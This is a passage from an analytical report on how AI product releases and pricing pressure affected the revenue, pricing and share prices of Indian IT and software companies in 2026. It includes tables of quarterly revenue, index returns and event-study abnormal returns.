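The share varies widely among smaller companies. Mphasis classified 66% of its $466 million of new contracts as AI-led, while Sonata Software put AI at 25% of its order book, according to EconoTimes' *Mint Reports Muted FY27 Outlook for India's Mid-Cap IT Sector* (2026). The two companies have different clients, and new contracts are not the same as an order book, but different definitions of AI work probably also explain some of the gap.

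Subtracting AI revenue from the total gives a rough test of how much of it is new.

| Revenue in the quarter | TCS, June | TCS, September | Infosys, June | Infosys, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $650 million | $775 million | $417 million | $540 million |
| Everything else | $6,974 million | $6,867 million | $4,665 million | $4,605 million |
| Total | $7,624 million | $7,642 million | $5,082 million | $5,145 million |

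From one quarter to the next, TCS's AI revenue rose by $125 million but its total revenue rose by only $18 million, so its non-AI revenue fell by about $107 million, or 1.5%. If TCS relabelled none of its older work as AI, that work shrank by the full amount. If the older work held steady, TCS relabelled about $107 million of it. At Infosys, non-AI revenue fell by about $60 million, or 1.3%. TCS rounds its annual rate of AI revenue to the nearest $100 million, so the change in its quarterly AI revenue could be wrong by up to $25 million.

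The truth is probably between these extremes. Nomura expected AI deflation to take 3% to 4% of revenue in FY27. Spread evenly over four quarters, that loss would explain more than half of the $107 million at TCS and most of the $60 million at Infosys. Weak demand could explain the rest, so relabelling is not needed to explain the figures.

The speed of the increase, 29% in one quarter, is more suspicious. Large companies usually take months to choose a supplier and start a project, and Systematix reported that sales were taking longer. The rise is easier to explain if IT companies reclassified some existing contracts as AI. But ANI reported that most AI projects were short, and short projects can start quickly.

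Total revenue matters more to shareholders than how much of it is labelled AI. TCS's revenue grew 0.2% in the quarter whether or not its AI work was new. The label is more important for forecasts, because anyone who expects AI revenue to keep growing at 20% or 30% a quarter has to assume that it isn't taken from the companies' other work.

### What clients paid for the same work

By December the evidence on prices was stronger than in February, when brokers mostly had to guess. webindia123 reported Nomura's finding that AI was saving clients 25% to 40%, compared with the 15% to 25% discounts IT companies typically gave at renewal before AI. The largest price cuts were in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services. Motilal Oswal and Jefferies had expected software maintenance to suffer.

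A hypothetical contract shows how these discounts can reduce revenue by 3% to 4% a year. A client pays $10 million a year and renews every four years. At renewal, a 20% discount, the midpoint of the older range, lowers the annual price to $8 million. A 32.5% discount, the midpoint of the newer range, lowers it to $6.75 million. The difference is $1.25 million, or 12.5% of the old price. If a quarter of all contracts are renewed each year, the larger discount takes about 3.1% more off revenue every year than the older one did.

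The example also helps explain why Nomura expected the loss to ease within two or three quarters. After one full cycle of renewals, every client has had the larger discount. Nomura thought a large part of the business had already been through one round of price cuts, and comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant suggested that price declines had stopped accelerating. The broker Kotak Neo also saw the pressure easing.

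But if agents can do much more of the work by the next renewal, the client will ask for a second discount. Systematix found that price pressure was broadly stable in the September quarter but thought it could intensify as models became more efficient, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Agents' results on freelance projects improved rapidly during 2026, which gives some indirect support to Systematix's warning.

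Some clients were also renegotiating deals before they came up for renewal. Anuj Sethi of Crisil said in July that clients' use of new AI-based services was leading to these renegotiations and slowing work on projects. Pai and Notaria had been watching for this in February.

Cognizant gave an example on its October results call. It said it had used AI to rebuild the software that Odyssey, a logistics company, uses to manage transport, at a net saving of 37% compared with the usual method.

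If Cognizant passed the whole saving on, it would need 59% more projects of this kind to bring in the same revenue. It might well get some of them if lower costs persuade more companies to replace old systems, as Nasscom expected. Systematix similarly expected falling AI costs to encourage projects. AI developers often charge by the token, a small unit of text or data, and cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to use AI for more tasks.

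The 37% is probably better than most clients could expect. Cognizant chose the example, and a rebuild is mostly new code. AI helped less with old code in the study by He and colleagues, so an IT company that maintains an old system rather than replacing it may save much less. Still, the figure falls within Nomura's range of 25% to 40%, so it does not look like an outlier.

Most brokers who expected new work to make up for lower prices did not expect this to happen soon. Nomura expected faster growth in FY28 and a clearer gain from AI in FY29. In August, CLSA thought the volume of AI work could outweigh the lost revenue by FY30, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

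### The reverse AI trade

Indian IT shares kept falling well after February. By 4 July the five largest IT companies were together worth about as much as the conglomerate Reliance Industries, according to Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCL Tech* (2026), which cited AI disruption and weak demand. The shares then recovered sharply, and the Nifty IT index returned 16.77% in July.

Business Today's *Nifty IT stocks rebound in July as semiconductor shares falter* (2026) asked whether the rebound was a "reverse AI trade", in which investors sold companies that supplied AI developers, such as chipmakers, and bought some of the companies whose work AI might replace. For most of the year they had done the opposite. The managing director of Equirus Wealth, an Indian investment firm, linked the July recovery to fading enthusiasm for the Korean and Taiwanese markets, which had risen strongly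 on AI.

The July gains did not last. Nifty IT rose another 5% in early trading on 15 September, during an argument about how fast companies should develop AI (Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Tech Mahindra, Wipro shares jump; Nifty IT rises 5%* (2026)). But TCS shares lost about 8% in the month to 8 October, when they closed at 2,075.25 rupees, down 35.7% since the start of the year and only 5% above their 12-month low.

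Nifty IT then had one of its best months of the year, while American technology shares fell.

| Index | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nifty IT | +18.06% |
| Nifty 50, large Indian companies | +1.95% |
| Nifty AI Catalysts, Indian suppliers of AI infrastructure | −3.79% |
| Nasdaq Composite, American shares with many technology companies | −5.3% |

The Indian figures include dividends. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns*, reported that Goldman Sachs found a similar gap using its own groups of shares. Indian IT companies beat the Nifty by 14 percentage points in October, while companies that supply AI infrastructure lagged it by six. Those suppliers had beaten the Nifty by 76 points over the first nine months of the year.

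Investors had begun to doubt that the money going into data centres would earn enough. Dhruvaraj cited an estimate from SBI Research, part of an Indian bank, that the combined debt of the seven largest American technology companies had risen by almost 45%, to $578 billion, by the middle of 2026. The broker Anand Rathi argued that Indian IT companies offered a cheaper way to profit from AI. They hold more cash than debt, need little equipment, and can earn fees for connecting AI models to clients' systems without building data centres themselves.

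If AI developers have to slow down because investors will not pay for more data centres, agents may threaten less programming work, but clients may also order fewer AI projects. Indian IT companies would gain most if AI stayed useful but became more expensive, because Indian engineers would then look cheaper next to agents. That is possible, but Systematix forecast instead that cheaper tokens would bring more work.

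The companies' results cannot explain much of the October rise. TCS reported revenue growth of 0.2% on 8 October, and its shares then gained almost 20% by 23 November. Fast growth in its AI revenue may have encouraged some buyers, but the same report implied that its other revenue was shrinking.

Trading in late November and early December also fits the reverse AI trade. Business Today used the term again in its report on the rise of 25 November, *TCS, Infosys, Mphasis shares climb as IT stocks see selective buying* (2026). On 1 December the Indian press reported Nomura's view that the threat to IT companies was overblown. Nifty IT still fell more than 1% that day, while AI shares abroad recovered, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stock* (2026). On 4 December Nasdaq futures dropped and HCLTech rose 3.84%, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?*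 (2026). A few days of trading prove little, but share prices seemed to depend more on sentiment about AI developers and chipmakers than on new information about Indian IT.

### Prices in late November compared with February

Even after the rally, TCS shares were about 17% below their price on 4 February, and Infosys shares about 24%.

| Company | 4 February | Late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
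| TCS | about 3,000 rupees | 2,484.60 rupees, 23 November | −17% |
| Infosys | about 1,530 rupees | 1,160.35 rupees, 26 November | −24% |

The two November prices are intraday prices from Business Today's *TCS, TechM, Infosys, LTM, Mphasis* (2026) and *Wipro, Infosys, HCL Tech, LTTS, TCS shares rally up to 5%* (2026). The February prices already include most or all of that day's fall of about 7%. Measured from the day before, the losses were roughly 23% and 30%.

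Dividends offset only a little of shareholders' losses. A share price normally drops by about the amount of the dividend, which shareholders receive in cash. TCS paid 12 rupees a share in July and another 12 in October, together 0.8% of the February price. Infosys proposed a final dividend of 25 rupees in April, or 1.6%. Including these dividends reduces the losses to about 16% for TCS and 22% for Infosys. Any other dividends in the period would reduce them slightly more, but TCS would have had to pay about 500 rupees a share to offset its loss entirely.

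Bonus shares could have distorted the comparison much more. If a company gives shareholders one free share for each one they own, the share price halves but their holdings are worth the same. Something like this probably happened at Tech Mahindra, whose shares traded at 1,802.30 rupees on 23 November and 915.30 rupees on 4 December, even though they rose on 4 December. There is no sign of it at TCS or Infosys. Both companies' earnings per share in dollars were almost the same in June 2026 as a year earlier, and would have dropped sharply if the profit had been divided among many more shares. A one-for-one issue after June would have halved the price, so losses of 17% and 24% make one unlikely.

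TCS earned more in rupees than a year earlier, so the lower share price reflects a lower price-earnings multiple. The 23 November price was about 16 times the September quarter's annualised profit, close to the 16.8 that Pai and Notaria considered fair in February, though their method may differ. Investors seem to have settled near that figure after valuing TCS at only 13 to 14 times its earnings in early October.

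### Nomura's optimism and the next 18 months of earnings

In its outlook for 2027, Nomura said the threat that AI would make Indian IT companies obsolete, which investors had feared in February, "appears overblown", according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI से IT कंपनियों को खतरा नहीं* (2026). It expected AI would probably add to the companies' growth overall. Nomura's main reason was that AI developers would need IT companies to help large businesses use AI products. Anthropic's partnerships with Infosys and TCS support this, although its own services venture competes for the same work.

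Nomura also saw an opportunity for IT service providers to buy multinationals' global capability centres, which some companies might sell over the next 12 to 24 months to recover their investment. Buying a centre would bring an IT company revenue and a long contract, but the growth would not be organic, and the company would also take on thousands of employees whose work AI might reduce.

Prateek Negudkar, a fund manager at Shriram AMC, was less enthusiastic about the shares. He did not dismiss the industry, but he expected earnings growth to stay under pressure for another 12 to 18 months and saw better opportunities elsewhere (Business Today's *Is it time to pare exposure to IT stocks?* (2026)). Both views could be right, because a company can be far from obsolete and still grow too slowly to be a good investment. Nomura itself warned that competition and currency movements could limit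 any improvement in margins.

Nomura expected AI to rise from about 10% of revenue to between 15% and 20% by the end of FY28, in March 2028. That range is consistent with either flat or growing total revenue. If an IT company starts with 100 rupees of revenue, 10 of them from AI, and its other revenue shrinks 4% a year, that other revenue falls from 90 rupees to about 85 after 18 months. Total revenue is then still about 100 rupees if AI makes up 15% of it, or about 106 rupees if AI makes up 20%, which is growth of almost 4% a year.

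## How much of the selling was caused by AI news

Press reports and brokers linked the falls to AI mainly because of when they happened. But investors were also responding to a trade deal, American jobs figures and companies' own results, sometimes on the same day. An event study estimates what a share would have returned without the news, to try to separate the effect of the news from these other influences.

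### Abnormal returns

The simplest assumption is that, without the AI news, the shares would have moved with the market. On 4 February the Nifty IT index fell 5.87% while the Nifty 50 rose 0.19%, a gap of about 6 percentage points, which is called the abnormal return. General pessimism about Indian shares cannot explain this gap, because the market rose.

Some shares usually move more than the market, so many studies first measure how a share has behaved in the past:

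expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β is the share's usual movement when the market moves 1%, and α is its average return when the market does not move. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) estimates this relationship over 120 trading days, ending ten days before the period under study so that the event cannot distort the estimate. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

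This correction is tiny for 4 February. If Nifty IT usually moved 1.2% for each 1% move in the market and α was zero, its expected return was 0.23% instead of 0.19%. The choice of benchmark matters more, because the Nifty 50 includes TCS, Infosys and other IT companies. If these made up a tenth of the index and fell as much as Nifty IT, the other companies in it rose by almost 0.9%, which widens Nifty IT's gap with them to 6.7 percentage points.

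An abnormal return does not show which news caused it. By the morning of 4 February, Indian investors could have been reacting to Anthropic's plugins, Palantir's promise of faster SAP migrations or Gartner's weak forecast, and the 6-point abnormal return includes any effects of all three.

### A Friday release and a Tuesday sell-off

An event study also needs a date. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) assigns news released before the market closes to that day, and later news to the next trading day. Anthropic released the plugins on Friday 30 January, so the event day (day 0) is either that Friday or Monday 2 February, but the heavy selling began on Tuesday 3 February.

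| Window, in trading days | If day 0 is Friday 30 January | If day 0 is Monday 2 February |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to +1 | 30 January to 2 February | 2 to 3 February |
| −1 to +1 | 29 January to 2 February | 30 January to 3 February |
| −3 to +3 | 27 January to 4 February | 28 January to 5 February |

With Friday as day 0, neither short window includes the 16% fall in Thomson Reuters. The long window does, but it also includes Gartner's forecast and several days of selling before the plugins came out.

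Part of the delay could be the time investors needed to work out why a set of instructions for reviewing contracts might matter to a legal publisher, especially as few people could use Cowork yet. The American market also reacted late to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In its list of AI releases, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) gives one date for the model's release, 20 January 2025, and another, a week later, for the market's reaction.

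Press coverage can end such a delay by drawing many investors' attention to the same news at once. But some of Tuesday's articles appeared because the shares were already falling.

Selling can also cause more selling. Some funds have to sell when their losses reach a limit, and other investors sell because they suspect that the first sellers know something. The fund manager Robeco wrote in *Software rethought* (2026) that the selling of software shares looked partly emotional, with some investors "just wanting to get out". Such selling helps explain why LegalZoom fell along with the owner of Westlaw, but not why the fall began on Tuesday. Gartner published its forecast that morning, before trading began, and this may explain the timing just as well as a late response to Friday's plugins. Daily prices cannot show which explanation is right, though minute-by-minute prices might.

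Software shares were already falling before the plugins came out on Friday, 30 January. ION Analytics' *The Wrong Apocalypse* (2026) names the plugins as the catalyst for a loss of more than $2 trillion, but counts that loss from 28 January. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* says products that Anthropic launched in late 2025 accelerated the sell-off. Both accounts say investors were afraid of AI, but they disagree on what triggered the fear.

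India's Nifty IT index rose 1.41% on Tuesday 3 February, but Indian trading ended before New York opened, so the rise doesn't show that Indian investors had dismissed the danger. The trade deal with the United States was also lifting Indian shares, which State Street says gained 4% on the day it was announced. If that was Tuesday's gain, Nifty IT was already 2.6 percentage points behind the market.

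The comparison is unfair to the IT companies because the deal cut tariffs on goods and they export services, so they had less to gain. Over Tuesday and Wednesday, Nifty IT lost 4.5% and finished about 8.7 points behind the market. A reasonable estimate of the abnormal return lies between those two figures, depending on how much the deal should have helped IT companies.

### Studies of AI news and share prices

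Green, Li and Papanikolaou studied the plugin launch in *Generative AI product displacement risk* (2026). They found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that investors were somewhat selective about which shares they sold. But many digital companies are also growth companies, so a general move out of growth shares could produce a similar pattern.

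A second study, Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), covers the COBOL episode later in February. Gong compared eight "legacy-service vendors", such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on old systems. The benchmark was the average return of seven control companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Gong treated 24 February as the event day.

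| Cumulative abnormal return | Service vendors | Financial users |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| 23 to 25 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 19 to 27 February | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the vendors fell about 5.5% on 23 February alone, the day of Anthropic's COBOL post. Most of their losses had already occurred by the day Gong calls the event. IBM fell 13% on 23 February, which by itself lowers an average of eight companies by 1.6 points.

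The timing fits the COBOL post well, but the size of the effect is less certain. The vendors fell 6.39% over three days, with a standard error of 1.4 points. These figures make the fall look more statistically significant than it is, because there was only one event, and eight companies falling on the same news are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

The benchmark is a bigger problem because its control companies include Salesforce and ServiceNow, which investors also feared AI would hurt. Trading in the control companies' shares rose almost as much as trading in the vendors' shares (0.70 against 0.73 on Gong's logarithmic scale). If AI news pushed the control companies' shares down too, the study understates the vendors' loss.

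The financial companies fell by almost 3% against the benchmark on 23 February, even though banks should gain if AI makes old systems cheaper to replace. Either investors thought AI would harm these companies in some other way, or something unrelated to COBOL was pushing their shares down. Gong also counted words such as "mainframe" and "COBOL" in companies' filings to measure their dependence on old technology. Companies with higher scores did not clearly fall more. Being a vendor was associated with an extra fall of 2.6 points, just short of significance at the 5% level.

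Gong's other two dates are harder to interpret. Around 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar on using Claude Code in service delivery, the vendors fell 2.2%. That is a large fall for a webinar to cause, and it happened before the plugins came out. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published research on AI and jobs, the vendors hardly moved but the financial companies fell 3.1%. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 the same day, and a conflict in the Middle East was unsettling markets, so the research may have contributed little to the fall. Gong calls the exercise illustrative, which seems right.

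Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski used a much larger sample. They measured weekly growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They then estimated each American share's "AI beta", which is how sensitive the share had been to that growth over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. They compared the 20% of shares with the highest AI betas to the 20% with the lowest around each of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

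| High-beta minus low-beta return, release day to day +5 | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 29 releases by the five leading developers | 1.73% | 0.93% |
| 36 releases by other developers | 0.98% | 0.25% |

The adjustment controls for the market, company size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent price trends. The 0.93% is significant only at the 10% level. Some releases came within days of each other, so their windows overlap. The gap between the two groups had also begun to widen before the release day. Investors may have anticipated the releases, or the shares may have been following a trend largely unrelated to the releases.

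These effects are small compared with the fall in February, when the Nifty IT index trailed the market by 6 percentage points in one day. Model releases do not usually move shares that much. The 29 events include the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February but not the plugins, and an average across all 29 cannot show the effect of any one event. AI beta also does not distinguish outsourcers or publishers from other companies.

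In the study, shares with high AI betas beat those with low ones by 0.60% a week over the whole sample, and still by 0.34% outside the weeks of the 29 releases. Investors seem to have changed their minds about AI gradually as well as in response to announcements, so a search for one decisive date may fail. In emerging markets, which include India, the weekly gap was 0.05% and not statistically significant.

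After OpenAI released ChatGPT, investors bought the sort of company they sold in February 2026. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) ranked companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 0.44% a day more than shares in the least exposed.

The opposite reaction makes sense because the same exposure to AI can help one company and harm another. A bank whose programmers work faster can save on wages, but an outsourcer that sells programmers' hours to the bank may lose revenue.

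### Where the lost value was supposed to go

If AI takes profits from software companies and outsourcers, somebody else should gain. Peterson estimates the revenue that would justify AI developers' valuations, though his study is not an event study. OpenAI and Anthropic together would need $2.79 trillion a year within ten years, or $733 billion on easier financial assumptions. In the $2.79 trillion case, about three quarters of their value comes from cash flows more than ten years away, so their valuations are at least as speculative as the fears about their rivals. Peterson stresses that the calculation cannot establish what investors expected.

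By his figures, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, or $1.23 trillion together. Software companies alone had lost about $2 trillion in market value by mid-February. Even if the two developers had been worth nothing before, their value would not account for the loss. Investors must have expected much of the benefit to go to customers through lower prices, or to other companies, or they had become less willing to bear the risk.

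*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) suggests that companies are safer if they own something AI needs to be useful, such as data or access to customers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, futures linked to Anthropic's and OpenAI's expected share listings fell 1.8% and 5.0%, much less than the shares of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. The paper presents this as an interpretation, not a causal finding. Investors did not follow this pattern on 3 February, when LSEG, which owns valuable price data, fell further than FactSet.

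### Interest rates, slow growth, high prices and poor results

Interest rates cannot explain much of the fall on the first two days. A rise in rates large enough to take 15% off a company's value would have pulled down most other shares too. The American jobs figures of 11 February are a more credible cause of the fall in Indian IT on 12 February, since they came out after Indian trading had closed. But they only made an early rate cut less likely. Software shares fell nearly 40% in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates aggressively, according to Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026). They fell nearly 30% between October 2025 and March 2026 without a similar rise in rates.

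BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) describes how investors had also begun to move out of large American companies and growth shares in late 2025, before the plugins. They moved into European, Japanese and especially emerging-market shares. This may have added to the selling of American software shares, but it should have helped Indian shares.

Weak demand made fears about AI more plausible. The adviser Goelzer observed in *Software Companies May Have to Rewrite Their Future* (2026) that growth in the number of paid users of business software had begun to slow along with hiring. Indian IT had grown slowly for years. This weakness helps explain why investors were so ready to sell, but they knew about most of it already, so it cannot explain why the shares fell on a particular Tuesday or Wednesday.

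High starting prices made some shares more vulnerable. On 16 February, Deutsche Bank described the fall as a correction of perhaps too optimistic expectations (Fortune, 2026). Even after much of the selling, American software shares traded at 22 times expected earnings, according to Robeco, with earnings expected to grow 45%. If that forecast is for the coming year and earnings grow 20% instead, the same multiple gives a price 17% lower. Indian IT shares, however, fell even though they were already about a fifth cheaper than usual relative to earnings.

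Companies' own news explains much of the fall in a few cases, such as Gartner on 3 February and S&P Global on 10 February. But Accenture, Capgemini and Cognizant each fell around 9% on 3 February without publishing anything. For companies like these, and for Indian IT on 4 February, AI news is the best explanation for most of the fall, though Anthropic's plugins were only part of that news.

The plugins account for much less of the longer decline. Thomson Reuters shares worth $100 at the start of 2025 were worth about $64 on 2 February 2026 and $54 a day later, so about $10 of the $46 loss, a little over a fifth, came on 3 February. Fear of AI start-ups such as Harvey caused some of the earlier loss.

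### Was the selling irrational?

On 6 February CNBC asked in a headline whether investors were in an "illogical" panic (cited in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, 2026). The case for calling it a panic was that little had changed in the companies' accounts. Forecasts of short-term earnings growth at American software companies even rose during February. MSCI also cited Anthropic's own research, which found that even in the most exposed occupations, people had automated only about a third of the tasks AI could feasibly do. Unemployment in those occupations had not risen since late 2022. MSCI suggested that investors might be changing their valuations faster than AI was changing the businesses.

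Selling before profits fell would not be irrational, because share prices are supposed to move before profits do. *A Bug in the Software* (Arrieta, 2026) reports that analysts' forecasts of longer-term growth had begun to fall while their near-term forecasts held up.

The breadth of the selling is better evidence that investors made a mistake. Goelzer thought the "blanket negative reaction" went too far, since large organisations find it slow and risky to replace their software. Stories also seem to have moved prices. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names a widely read post by Citrini Research as one catalyst. The post imagined AI destroying the business of many established companies, though Citrini called it a scenario, not a forecast. A scenario contains no new facts about Claude or Westlaw, but it might still draw investors' attention to a risk they had neglected.

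An event study can measure a large abnormal return, but it cannot check whether the beliefs behind it were reasonable. Suppose a share costs $100, and investors come to believe there is a 30% chance that AI will halve the company's value. A fair price is then 70% of $100 plus 30% of $50, or $85, so the share falls 15%. The price will later return to $100 if the threat fades, or fall to $50 if AI does take the business. The original 15% fall was reasonable in both cases, provided that 30% was a reasonable estimate.

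If investors usually overreact to AI news, the shares they sell should on average do better than the market afterwards. This could be tested across many unrelated episodes, but February adds little evidence because dozens of companies fell on the same few pieces of news. By the autumn, Thomson Reuters and RELX had regained what they lost on 3 February, while TCS and Infosys were still well below their February prices.

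Share prices seem to contain some information about what AI agents will change. Borri and colleagues measured how strongly American companies' shares moved with the use of AI agents, with a high score meaning that the shares tended to rise when people used agents more. A company that scored one standard deviation above average later had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over six months, mostly because it advertised fewer junior jobs. This suggests that investors can spot companies that will hire less as agents spread. The study doesn't show whether they can also spot companies that will lose customers.
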